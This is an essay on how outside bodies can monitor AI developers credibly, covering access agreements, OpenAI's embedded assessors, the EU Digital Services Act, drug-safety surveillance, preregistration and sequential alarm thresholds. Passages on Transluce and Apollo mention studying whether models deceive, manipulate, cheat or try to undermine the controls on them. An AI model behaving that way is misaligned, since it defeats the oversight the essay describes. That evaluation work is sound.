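A redaction clause sets what the developer may remove from a report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed limiting this to security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive and third-party confidential information, and barring developers from removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The terms were looser when METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. The company could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.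 Readers can see how much is missing if the monitor marks every cut and states whether it affects a conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four developers, did not mark each omission.

The publication clause determines whether the report comes out. Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade nervous companies to take part, but a reader who saw dates and no findings could reasonably suspect bad news. Companies sometimes accept less control over publication. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. Readers can check whether the agreement sets a publication deadline and whether the monitor met it.

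### Appeals and termination

Someone has to settle disputes about access and redactions. METR's published account of its work at Anthropic in March describes no formal procedure to follow if the company refused to fix a problem. Charnock and colleagues propose taking concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body and, for the most serious concerns, to a government agency. They also want the agreement to protect whistleblowers and to shield evaluators from lawsuits over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Readers can check who hears the final appeal and whether they answer to the developer's management. If the agreement requires both sides to publish the outcome, readers can also see how often the monitor wins.

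The termination clause in an access agreement determines how much a monitor can lose by displeasing the developer. It should list the permitted reasons for ending access, require notice, and let the monitor publish what it has already found. Outsiders could then tell whether access had ended early and whether the stated reason was on the list.

### Meta's 2020 election study

The largest trial of such an arrangement took place at Meta, then called Facebook, during the 2020 US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of 17 outside academics, who worked with the company's researchers to study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters.

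Meta's research with outside academics had unusually strong safeguards. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the papers. The team preregistered its studies. Meta could review drafts for privacy and legal problems but could not veto a result. However, Meta paid for the research, and only its employees could work with the raw data on individual users.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that replaced Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one for a random group of consenting users. Over three months, the change had no detectable effect on political polarisation. It raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, though from a low base, which made Facebook's usual algorithm appear to filter out misinformation.

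The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think others should copy the arrangement. In his view, the academics were independent because Meta had allowed them to be. Meta's systems are also so complicated that outside researchers don't know what they have failed to ask about, and the company has little incentive to tell them.

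A dispute in 2024 illustrated his point. Partway through the experiment, after the November 2020 election, Facebook made emergency changes to its feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) showed that these changes reduced the misinformation seen by the comparison group, which was still using the ordinary feed. They argued that the original paper hadn't accounted for this, so readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's algorithm filters out misinformation in normal times.

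Guess and colleagues stood by their comparison, and it remains a fair test of the feed as Facebook ran it in those months. The criticism concerns whether the result applies to other periods. Preregistration could not have prevented this problem, because the researchers followed their plan while the product changed. The press had reported some of the emergency measures in late 2020, but a clause requiring Meta to supply a dated list of changes to the feed, for publication with the results, would have made them known to every reader.

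### Half the users missing from Social Science One

An earlier project, Social Science One, was meant to give academics access to Facebook's data, but the data they received was incomplete. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set it up in 2018. Charitable foundations paid for the research, and academics, not Facebook, were to choose the projects. Facebook would supply the data but have no right to approve the findings.

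The data arrived late, partly because of concerns about privacy. In early 2020 Facebook released figures on about 38 million web links, showing how many people had viewed, shared or reacted to each. It had added random errors to the figures so that nobody could work out what any one person had done, but researchers knew about them and could allow for them.

Researchers used data from Facebook for about a year and a half without knowing that it left out about half of the company's American users. The dataset included only people who had engaged with enough political pages for Facebook to estimate their political leanings. In 2021, Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the figures did not match a separate Facebook report on its most widely viewed content. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

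An omission like this can badly distort a result. If 4% of the views by politically active users were of false stories, and 1% of those by an equally large and active group of other users, the true figure would be 2.5%, but the dataset would show 4%. That error would make Facebook look worse, so the omission did not necessarily serve the company. Giglietto could find the omission only because Facebook had published a second set of figures. Planted accounts might also have revealed it, provided some of them had shown no interest in politics.

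### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

Embedded assessors depend on similar agreements. On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four organisations: Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire.

The fullest published terms of access are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating by models. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it provides computing, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and may screen them for security, confidentiality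 and conflicts of interest.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for the removal of trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce can request more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or directly to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

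The most restrictive term bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Internal models caused the Hugging Face incident, so the public report will leave out the kind of model responsible. Transluce will publish nothing about these models whether it finds something alarming or nothing wrong, so the lack of published results is not evidence either way. The committee will know more, but its members sit on the board of the foundation behind OpenAI.

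Apollo Research, which normally charges for its work, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal such attempts. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

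Apollo's terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also bar it from publishing something it learned in a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information is missing, but not what it is.

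METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). METR can sample versions of the model saved during training, along with records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitoring detected. It sets its own priorities within that run, and its policy rules out payment. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

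Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should expect less from it as a check on the company.

Several critics say that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors, but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from a much stronger commitment. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance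 contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious complaint might reasonably keep quiet.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, said the access is deep and covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Both statements can be true, since an assessor can have deep access to a few sensitive systems without an employee's freedom to look around.

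The terms do let readers see many of the limits, which helps them judge the findings. In their earlier investigation, METR and Redwood could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they delegated substantial analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI did extend their visit from two days to six so that they could address weaknesses in earlier drafts. Readers who know this can treat that investigation's findings as useful but incomplete.

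Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months fall well short of continuous assessment, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027. Until they agree on the details, Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

### Access by legal right in Europe

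The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data even if the company has not invited them. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, a researcher who wants a company's internal data applies to a national regulator, which checks the project and then sends the company a formal request. The research must concern risks to European society, such as threats to elections or public health, or the company's efforts to reduce those risks. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge.

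The company has 15 days to object, and can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. The company can still delay and argue, but it cannot refuse a researcher because it disliked their earlier work.

Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since 29 October 2025. A separate part of Article 40 covers public data. In December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to such data.

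The Digital Services Act now covers one AI chatbot, ChatGPT, which the notice *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classifies as a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties on data access, risk assessment and independent audits will apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users. They expect many questions about the designation to be settled only as the Commission begins to supervise the service. One is presumably how much a researcher could learn about conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web.

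The designation is too recent to have produced studies of ChatGPT. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. The Act normally allows four months from notification, which would put the deadline at the end of December.

Researchers with a legal right to the data do not have to fear losing the company's next invitation, but the regulator gains power over which projects go ahead, and anyone who thinks governments steer monitors will distrust that power. The company also still prepares the data, so these researchers need checks on completeness as much as invited ones do. Article 40 would not by itself have revealed that Social Science One's figures left out half the American users.

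### Sending the question to the data

The US Food and Drug Administration avoids moving sensitive records. In 2007 Congress told the agency to build a system for tracking the safety of medicines on the market. The system, Sentinel, draws on the records of many millions of patients, which insurers and health systems keep behind their own security and convert to a common format. When the agency has a question, a coordinating centre writes a program and sends it to each insurer and health system. They run the program themselves and send back the results, usually as counts, so the centre rarely needs to see an individual's file.

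Sentinel is most useful when raw reports are misleading. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in the United States in 2010, the agency received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors may have been more inclined to report a problem with a new drug than with warfarin, which they had used for decades. An early analysis through Sentinel's pilot network compared bleeding rates among new users of each drug and found no sign of a higher rate with dabigatran, but it adjusted little for differences between the two groups. A later agency study of older Americans found fewer strokes with dabigatran than with warfarin, but more major bleeding in the stomach and gut.

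An AI monitor could use the same design to count, say, how many conversations per million include a user asking about suicide and getting dangerous advice. Each developer would run the program on its own logs, and no conversation would leave the company. Readers could inspect the program, and the monitor could publish how many developers had run it and how many had refused.

The comparison with Sentinel is weak in one respect. Sentinel's partners do not make the drugs, so an insurer has little reason to hide a side effect. A developer that searches its own logs is more like a drug company that searches its own patients' files. It could run the program on an incomplete set of conversations and send back a count that is accurate only for that set. To guard against this, the monitor would have to plant test conversations or send someone to watch the program run.

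Hospitals, schools and employers that use AI would be closer equivalents to Sentinel's partners. Those that keep records of how the systems perform could answer a monitor's questions without giving the developer a say in who asks. They would first have to agree on a common format, which would be slow because the field has so few shared standards. They would also have no records of people's private conversations with chatbots at home, so a monitor would still need the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access to study those.

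## Fixing questions, measures and alarm thresholds in advance

Once a monitoring body has the data, it has to decide what to count. To find out whether a chatbot has given dangerous medical advice more often since its last update, it could count answers that a doctor calls dangerous, answers that contradict official guidelines, complaints from users or news reports of injuries. It could compare this month with last month or the same month a year ago, and include or leave out people who were plainly testing the system. All of these choices are defensible. An honest analyst who expects to find harm may try several, find an increase with one, and conclude that this one captures the problem best.

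That habit makes an alarm much weaker evidence of harm. The honest monitor in the earlier example raised a false alarm in 10% of cases without harm. If its analyst tries five measures with unrelated errors and reports whichever one points to harm, the false alarm rate rises to 41%. An alarm then raises a reader's estimate of harm from 30% to only 51%, compared with 79% when the monitor uses a single measure. Real measures overlap, so the loss would usually be smaller, but readers who see only the reported measure can't tell how large it is.

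The problem is worse in AI research because an extra run takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas another experiment on people costs enough to discourage researchers from trying new versions until they get the result they want. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data cleaning, the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. They could even have picked three models from different families that all agreed, which would have looked like a careful check.

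Preregistration removes this freedom if the plan is specific. "Answers that two of three doctors rate as likely to cause injury, per million conversations" leaves much less room for later choices than "serious incidents per month". The analyst can still look at everything else, but readers know which measure was the test. The juror experiment suggested that the public gives preregistration little credit, so the case for it rests mainly on whether it makes findings more accurate.

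### Heart trials and psychology papers

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Investigators had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication. This public register requires them to name their main outcome in advance.

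Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the one they had declared. If the investigators had been able to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of these trials could have reported a success, which is not far from the earlier 57%.

However, registration arrived at the same time as other changes, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim, but they examined several rival explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo was about the same in both periods (60% and 64%), so tougher competition for later treatments is an unlikely explanation. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have pushed the results towards success. Nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied, so the shrinking supply of good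 new heart drugs is also an unlikely explanation. Better routine care is harder to rule out, because it leaves a new treatment less to improve. The institute had also become more directly involved in running its trials.

The figures on deaths also suggest that registration isn't the whole explanation. Investigators have little room to redefine death, yet the number of trials in which the treatment significantly reduced deaths from any cause fell too, from five to at most one. With so few trials, that drop could be chance. Very large trials often fail to show a significant benefit in any case. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials, found one on the main outcome in only 33.

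Psychology has tried a stricter procedure, the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results were positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

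The 96% can't accurately reflect everything psychologists tested. As Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology*, their studies have often been too small to detect the effects they were looking for, which means many should have produced negative results even if every hypothesis was true. But the two sets of papers differ in other ways. Many registered reports repeat earlier studies, sometimes because somebody doubted them, and Scheel notes that the gap may be smaller for original work. Researchers with a risky idea may also prefer a format that guarantees publication.

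Scheel and colleagues think the gap plausibly reflects less selective publication, fewer false positives, or both. The cause matters because ordinary preregistration comes with no promise to publish. Vaccaro cites early evidence that preregistered studies report more null results (findings that the expected effect did not appear), but some of that evidence includes registered reports. Psychologists matched 193 ordinary preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that had no preregistration and found almost identical shares of positive results, 69% and 68%. Much of the drop in positive results in registered reports may therefore come from the journal's promise to publish. A monitor that files a plan but keeps the right to withhold an unwelcome result may gain little accuracy from the plan.

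### Looking at the data every week

Trial investigators can wait until the end to analyse their data, but a monitoring body checks a system repeatedly over months, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If it tested a new week of data every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 93% chance of at least one within a year. Testing all the data collected so far raises this risk more slowly, because each test overlaps with the one before, but the risk still grows.

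The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention faced this problem with vaccines. Its Vaccine Safety Datalink takes weekly data from electronic health records and uses the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) to look for illnesses that follow vaccination more often than expected. By 2017 the system was monitoring all new childhood vaccines and some adult ones this way, according to *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2017).

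The test compares two explanations for a count. Let m be the number of events the monitor expects by now if nothing has changed, and c the number it has observed. If events occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare events. An increase in the rate to R times its normal level then changes the probability of the observed count by a factor of R^c × e^(−(R − 1)m). This factor is largest when R equals c/m, and the test uses that value, which is why it is called "maximised". Taking the natural logarithm gives, for c above m:

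c ln(c/m) − (c − m)

The monitor updates this figure as events arrive and raises an alarm if it reaches a critical value chosen before monitoring began.

If a chatbot has given dangerous medical advice about once per million conversations, a monitor would expect 10 dangerous answers in the ten million conversations after an update. If the monitor finds 20, the statistic is 20 × ln 2 − 10, or about 3.86, which means the count is about 48 times as probable if the rate has doubled as it is if the rate is unchanged. That ratio overstates the evidence, because the test uses the increase that best fits the count and had many earlier chances to find one.

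Whether 3.86 justifies an alarm depends on how long the monitor planned to watch. Kulldorff and Silva give critical values that keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% over the whole planned period, which they measure by the number of events expected if nothing has changed. If the monitor planned to stop at 20 expected events (here, 20 million conversations), the critical value is 3.63, so it should raise the alarm. If it planned to continue to 100, the critical value is 3.95, so it should keep watching. With 21 dangerous answers instead of 20, the statistic would have been 4.58, high enough to raise the alarm under either plan.

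A monitor that could choose the period afterwards could therefore decide whether the same 20 answers were alarming. The table gives Kulldorff and Silva's figures for four planned period lengths.

| Planned length, in expected events | Critical value | Chance of an alarm if the rate rises by half | Chance of an alarm if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.47 | 28% | 69% |
| 20 | 3.63 | 45% | 92% |
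| 50 | 3.82 | 80% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3.95 | 98% | Over 99% |

The start date also matters. An earlier version of the paper, Kulldorff and Silva (2015), includes lower critical values for monitors that start late, because they look at the data fewer times. With a plan for 20 expected events, a monitor that first looked after ten would need a statistic of only 2.26. A monitor that had been watching all along could use this lower threshold by pretending it had just started, unless it had published its start date.

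Without a minimum number of events, the test can raise an alarm over a single event that comes early enough. In the plan for 20 expected events, one dangerous answer would trigger an alarm if the monitor had expected only 0.009 by then. Anyone who thinks monitors profit from fear would take such an alarm as proof. Kulldorff and Silva suggest requiring at least three to six events. This also improves the test, because ruling out the earliest alarms allows a lower critical value later. With a minimum of three events, the critical value falls from 3.63 to 3.29, the chance of detecting a doubling rises from 92.1% to 93.6%, and the alarm comes slightly sooner on average.

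The 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm applies to one harm. A body that tracked 20 unrelated harms at that limit would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so its plan should list every harm and set a stricter limit for each. An alarm doesn't establish a cause. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly checks with MaxSPRT, in which the researchers ran further analyses whenever a result crossed the threshold.

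### What an absence of alarms means

A monitor with no published threshold may stay quiet because it found nothing, because it didn't look, or because it looked and decided the figures weren't worth mentioning, and readers can't tell which. If the monitor has published its threshold and shows that it followed the plan, readers can judge how much to infer from its silence.

A reader might see a 30% chance that the update doubled the rate of dangerous advice and otherwise assume that nothing changed. If monitoring runs to 20 expected events without an alarm, that chance falls to about 3%, because a doubling would have triggered an alarm 92% of the time. For a second reader, who sees a 30% chance of a 50% increase, the chance falls only to about 20%. Continuing to 100 expected events would lower it to 1%, but would take 100 million conversations. An alarm in the shorter plan would raise the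 first reader's estimate to 89% and the second's to 79%.

A monitor should therefore publish the smallest increase it can reliably detect along with its threshold. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) proposes a similar rule for whole monitoring programmes. It would count a risk to a particular age group as covered only if the programme had a way to measure it, a defined baseline and a threshold for escalating concerns. Readers could then tell when a risk was missing from the reports because nobody was checking for it.

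A threshold set in advance can still be badly chosen, as the prosecutor example showed. But with MaxSPRT, outsiders can calculate the false-alarm rate before monitoring starts and raise any objections then.

### When the model, the classifier or the baseline changes

Unlike a vaccine, which stays much the same from week to week, an AI product can change partway through a study, as Facebook's feed did in 2020. This is simple to handle in a controlled test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) recorded the exact version of each of three models, using a program that checked the version after every reply and stopped if it had changed.

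A monitor can't stop the public from using an updated chatbot, so its plan has to cover updates. The monitor could start a new count for each version and divide the 5% false-alarm allowance among the versions. If the developer makes a change that the plan doesn't cover, the monitor can publish a dated amendment that states which results it had already seen. Readers can then judge whether the monitor wrote the new rule because the product changed or because of those results.

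The measuring tool can change too. Nobody can read ten million conversations, so monitors use AI classifiers to label them. Suppose the old classifier caught half of all dangerous answers and its replacement catches every one. The monitor expects 10 dangerous answers, based on the old records, but finds 20. The statistic reaches 3.86 even though the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed.

Something similar happened early in US vaccine monitoring. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the Datalink's developers tested their methods on an old whooping cough vaccine that earlier studies had linked to more seizures than its replacement. To their dismay, the old vaccine appeared safer. The raw data from each site showed strong trends over time in recorded seizures, most likely because data collection had improved.

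MaxSPRT allows only for chance, so it does not correct for bias in the data. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* treats that bias as a separate problem that needs its own correction. For a chatbot, the monitor could have the classifier relabel the same old conversations every month. If the number of answers it labelled dangerous went up, the classifier must have changed.

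Using one frozen version of the classifier throughout prevents this kind of drift. But a frozen classifier may miss new slang or be consistently wrong, and a developer may withdraw the model it runs on. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance from nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to keep graders constant and to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. A random sample of a few hundred conversations would almost certainly miss an event that occurs once per million, so the monitor would need to add conversations that the classifier had flagged or scored as borderline.

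People who follow the same instructions as a classifier can miss the same things. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, studied harm from what AI models leave out of medical answers, such as a safe schedule for coming off a sedative. A quick AI judge found no harmful omission in 86.6% of the answers where a more detailed evaluation found one. When two physicians scored 100 answers using the quick judge's scoring guide, they agreed with the judge at least about as closely as they agreed with each other. Gringras concludes that the fault lay in the guide. The judge would have passed a check against human labels based on that guide, so someone also needs to question the definitions.

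Later corrections can undermine an alarm as well, for instance when a reviewer finds that an answer flagged as dangerous was part of a novel. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives a vaccine example in which, by chance, a third of illnesses would fall in the first four weeks after vaccination and the rest in the following eight. If all four recorded illnesses fall in the first four weeks, the probability of this by chance is 1.2%, low enough to raise an alarm under their plan. If a doctor later corrects the date of one, the probability of at least three falling there is 11%, and the alarm was unjustified. Some monitors freeze the data as they stood on the day, even when the data turn out to be wrong. Silva and Maro find this unsatisfactory and instead set a threshold from the start that allows for a stated number of corrections.

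The expected count is probably the least reliable number in the chatbot example. If the true rate before the update was 1.2 per million, the monitor should have expected 12 dangerous answers, and finding 20 gives a statistic of only 2.22. Silva and Maro describe a version of MaxSPRT that treats the baseline as uncertain, which analysts prefer when the historical group is less than five times as large as the group they plan to monitor. A new AI product has no history. The monitor could use the first few months as a baseline, but it would then miss any harm present from the start.

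The assumption that events are independent can also fail. If somebody posts a trick for getting dangerous advice and thousands of people copy it, the count may jump even though the model hasn't changed. The public may still want to know about that, but it is a different finding from a change in the model, so the plan should specify whether the monitor counts every copy or each trick once.

### Plans that developers could exploit

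If a monitor publishes its plan, the developer learns what will be measured. A developer that knew which 500 questions the monitor would ask each month could train its model to answer those well and neglect the rest. The International Network notes that keeping test questions or answers private reduces the similar risk of models scoring well because they trained on the test. But if the whole plan is private, readers can't be sure the monitor wrote it before seeing the results.

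A sealed plan addresses both problems. The monitor runs its plan through a hash function, a calculation that turns any document into a short string of characters, and publishes only the string. Nobody can practically recover the plan from the string, but changing even one comma in the plan produces a different string. When the study ends, the monitor releases the plan, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the plan hasn't changed. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), which compares ways of instructing a language model tuned for longevity research, identifies its files with such strings.

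A dishonest monitor could seal ten plans and open only the one that gave the result it wanted. An outside registry could prevent this by numbering every sealed plan and opening them all on dates fixed in advance. Opening a plan also reveals its questions, so the monitor would have to write new ones for the next round and check that they were as difficult as the old ones.

### What preregistration has changed in AI studies

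Some AI researchers now preregister their work, although the examples from 2026 are controlled tests, not studies of products in everyday use. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, explain why ordinary preregistration is weak in research that uses AI classifiers. Investigators in a medical trial register before the results exist, but a researcher using an AI classifier can try dozens of prompts on existing data and then register the one that gives the desired answer.

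Their remedy is to register the prompt, then run it on the next suitable model released by any of several named companies. They tested this on two tasks where they knew the truth. In one, models had to spot AI-written text among 100 scientific reviews from 2020, before the public had chatbots that could write them. In the other, models guessed which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The later day was lower about half the time. The team tried 11 set-ups on 20 models. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, the next model failed to reproduce it in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

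The team also preregistered its own experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven false effects from the previous model disappeared. Real effects that the team added to the diary data showed up about as often on the next model as on a repeat with the same model. The wait for a new model was also short, averaging about two weeks.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect in the diary task if a model chose the later day at least 53% of the time, although a conventional test on 100 pairs would require 59%. Some of the false effects may therefore have been random variation that any repeat would have removed. Waiting for a new model also conflicts with freezing a classifier, so the method suits a one-off study better than continuous monitoring.

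*IatroBench* shows how a plan can help readers even when the researcher departs from it. Gringras compared how models answered the same medical problem when a patient asked and when a doctor did. He had predicted that models with more safety training would withhold more from patients than from doctors, but reported that the data, from only five models, did not support this. His plan also required leaving out empty answers from GPT-5.2. With those answers left out, the results suggest that the model withheld more from patients than from doctors, while counting them as the worst possible omissions would suggest the reverse.

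Gringras also broke the plan by using scores from a pilot run that he had promised not to use. They made up 540 of the 785 scores behind his detailed evaluation. He lists this as a deviation, so readers can give those results less weight. A separate AI judge also found that models withheld more from patients, but the difference was smaller, at 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.38 in the detailed evaluation.

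Vaccaro's preregistration template would make such problems easier to see. Researchers use it to record the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the version of any AI judge, the rules for excluding answers, and what they tried during pilot testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting format for AI evaluations, similarly covers whether developers published a verifiable plan before building an evaluation.

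In Vaccaro's template, researchers also declare which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory. Monitors need the exploratory category because people will use AI systems in ways that nobody foresaw. If a monitor notices that users have begun to ask a chatbot for help with illegal surgery, it should report this at once, marked as exploratory, and then register a test to run on later conversations.

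Researchers differ in how they handle departures from the plan. Gringras kept his conclusions and disclosed the deviation. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts*, the plan for the fourth study required the researchers to downgrade every claim to "descriptive only" if they recorded any deviation. They recorded one, and reported that study without a verdict. That rule stops researchers from explaining a deviation away, but it also gives a less scrupulous team a reason not to record small ones. Under a milder rule, somebody would have to judge how much each deviation matters, and a suspicious reader will not want the monitor to do it.

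## Review by people who expect a different answer

A monitor could instead let its opponents judge how much a departure from the plan matters. In an adversarial review, people who want or expect a different result examine the methods and findings. These reviewers have a motive to look for mistakes that a friendly reviewer might miss, and their approval is hard to dismiss as a favour.

Objections from reviewers who expect a different answer are easier to dismiss than objections from impartial ones. Suppose a reader gives a study a 50% chance of being sound. An impartial team would confirm 90% of sound studies and 20% of flawed ones, while a hostile team would confirm only 50% of sound studies and 2% of flawed ones. Confirmation by the impartial team raises the reader's estimate to 82%, and confirmation by the hostile team raises it to 96%. But rejection by the hostile team lowers the estimate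 only to 34%, compared with 11% for the impartial team. Hostile reviewers are therefore most useful to a monitor whose work is good, while impartial reviewers are more useful to a reader who wants to know whether the work is bad.

Critics' influence also depends on when they arrive and what they can do. The table compares four arrangements.

| Form of review | Who chooses the critics | When they enter | What they may see | Whether they can block a finding |
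|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal peer review | The editor | After the authors have written the paper | The paper, sometimes the data | They can advise rejection, but the authors can try another journal |
| Reanalysis by another team | Ideally a body that both sides accept | After publication | The original data | No |
| Joint study by opponents | The opponents themselves | Before anyone collects data | Everything | Either side can walk out |
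| Participation by interested parties | The investigating body | While investigators gather facts | The facts, but not the analysis in progress | No |

### The climate panel's published comments

Journals often keep reviewers' comments confidential, so a sceptical reader can't tell what the critics objected to. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, publishes its reviewers' comments. Experts register through a website to comment on the first draft of a report, governments join them for the second, and the authors respond in writing to every comment (IPCC, 2024). The panel releases the drafts, comments and responses once the report is final, so anyone who thinks the authors ignored an objection can look it up.

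Answering review comments takes a lot of work. The 2021 report on physical science had 234 lead authors and received 78,007 comments, or about 333 per author, according to Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy*. In a survey of those authors, the IPCC (2023) noted that the number of comments had grown by more than 260% since the fourth assessment in 2007. Reviewers also come mostly from rich countries and comment more on the early sections of a chapter than on the later ones. An AI monitor that reports every month could hardly answer this many comments each time, but it could put its definitions and methods through such a review once a year.

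Governments have more power than other reviewers because they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They can keep a sentence out of the summary, but not out of the chapters behind it. In October 2021 the BBC reported on leaked comments in which several governments asked the authors to play down the need to move quickly away from fossil fuels. *IPCC: How the comments work* (Norwegian Environment Agency, 2021) defended government comments as a legitimate part of the process. Readers can compare the drafts with the final chapters to check whether the authors gave in.

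### Reanalysing the Six Cities study

In 1993 Douglas Dockery and his colleagues at Harvard reported that people in the most polluted of six American cities had a 26% higher death rate than people in the least polluted. They had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. A study of 552,138 adults recruited by the American Cancer Society found a 17% difference in death rates between its most and least polluted cities. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on these studies when it set the first national limits on fine particles in the air.

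Industry spokesmen expected the limits to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while the EPA estimated $6 billion to $8 billion. Manufacturers and their allies in Congress demanded that Harvard release the raw data. An industry-backed group sent protesters in white lab coats to Capitol Hill carrying signs with the same demand, according to *Prevailing winds* (2012), the Harvard School of Public Health's own account of the fight. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality. James Ware, then the school's acting dean, said another reason was that nobody relished having "a hostile group combing through your data".

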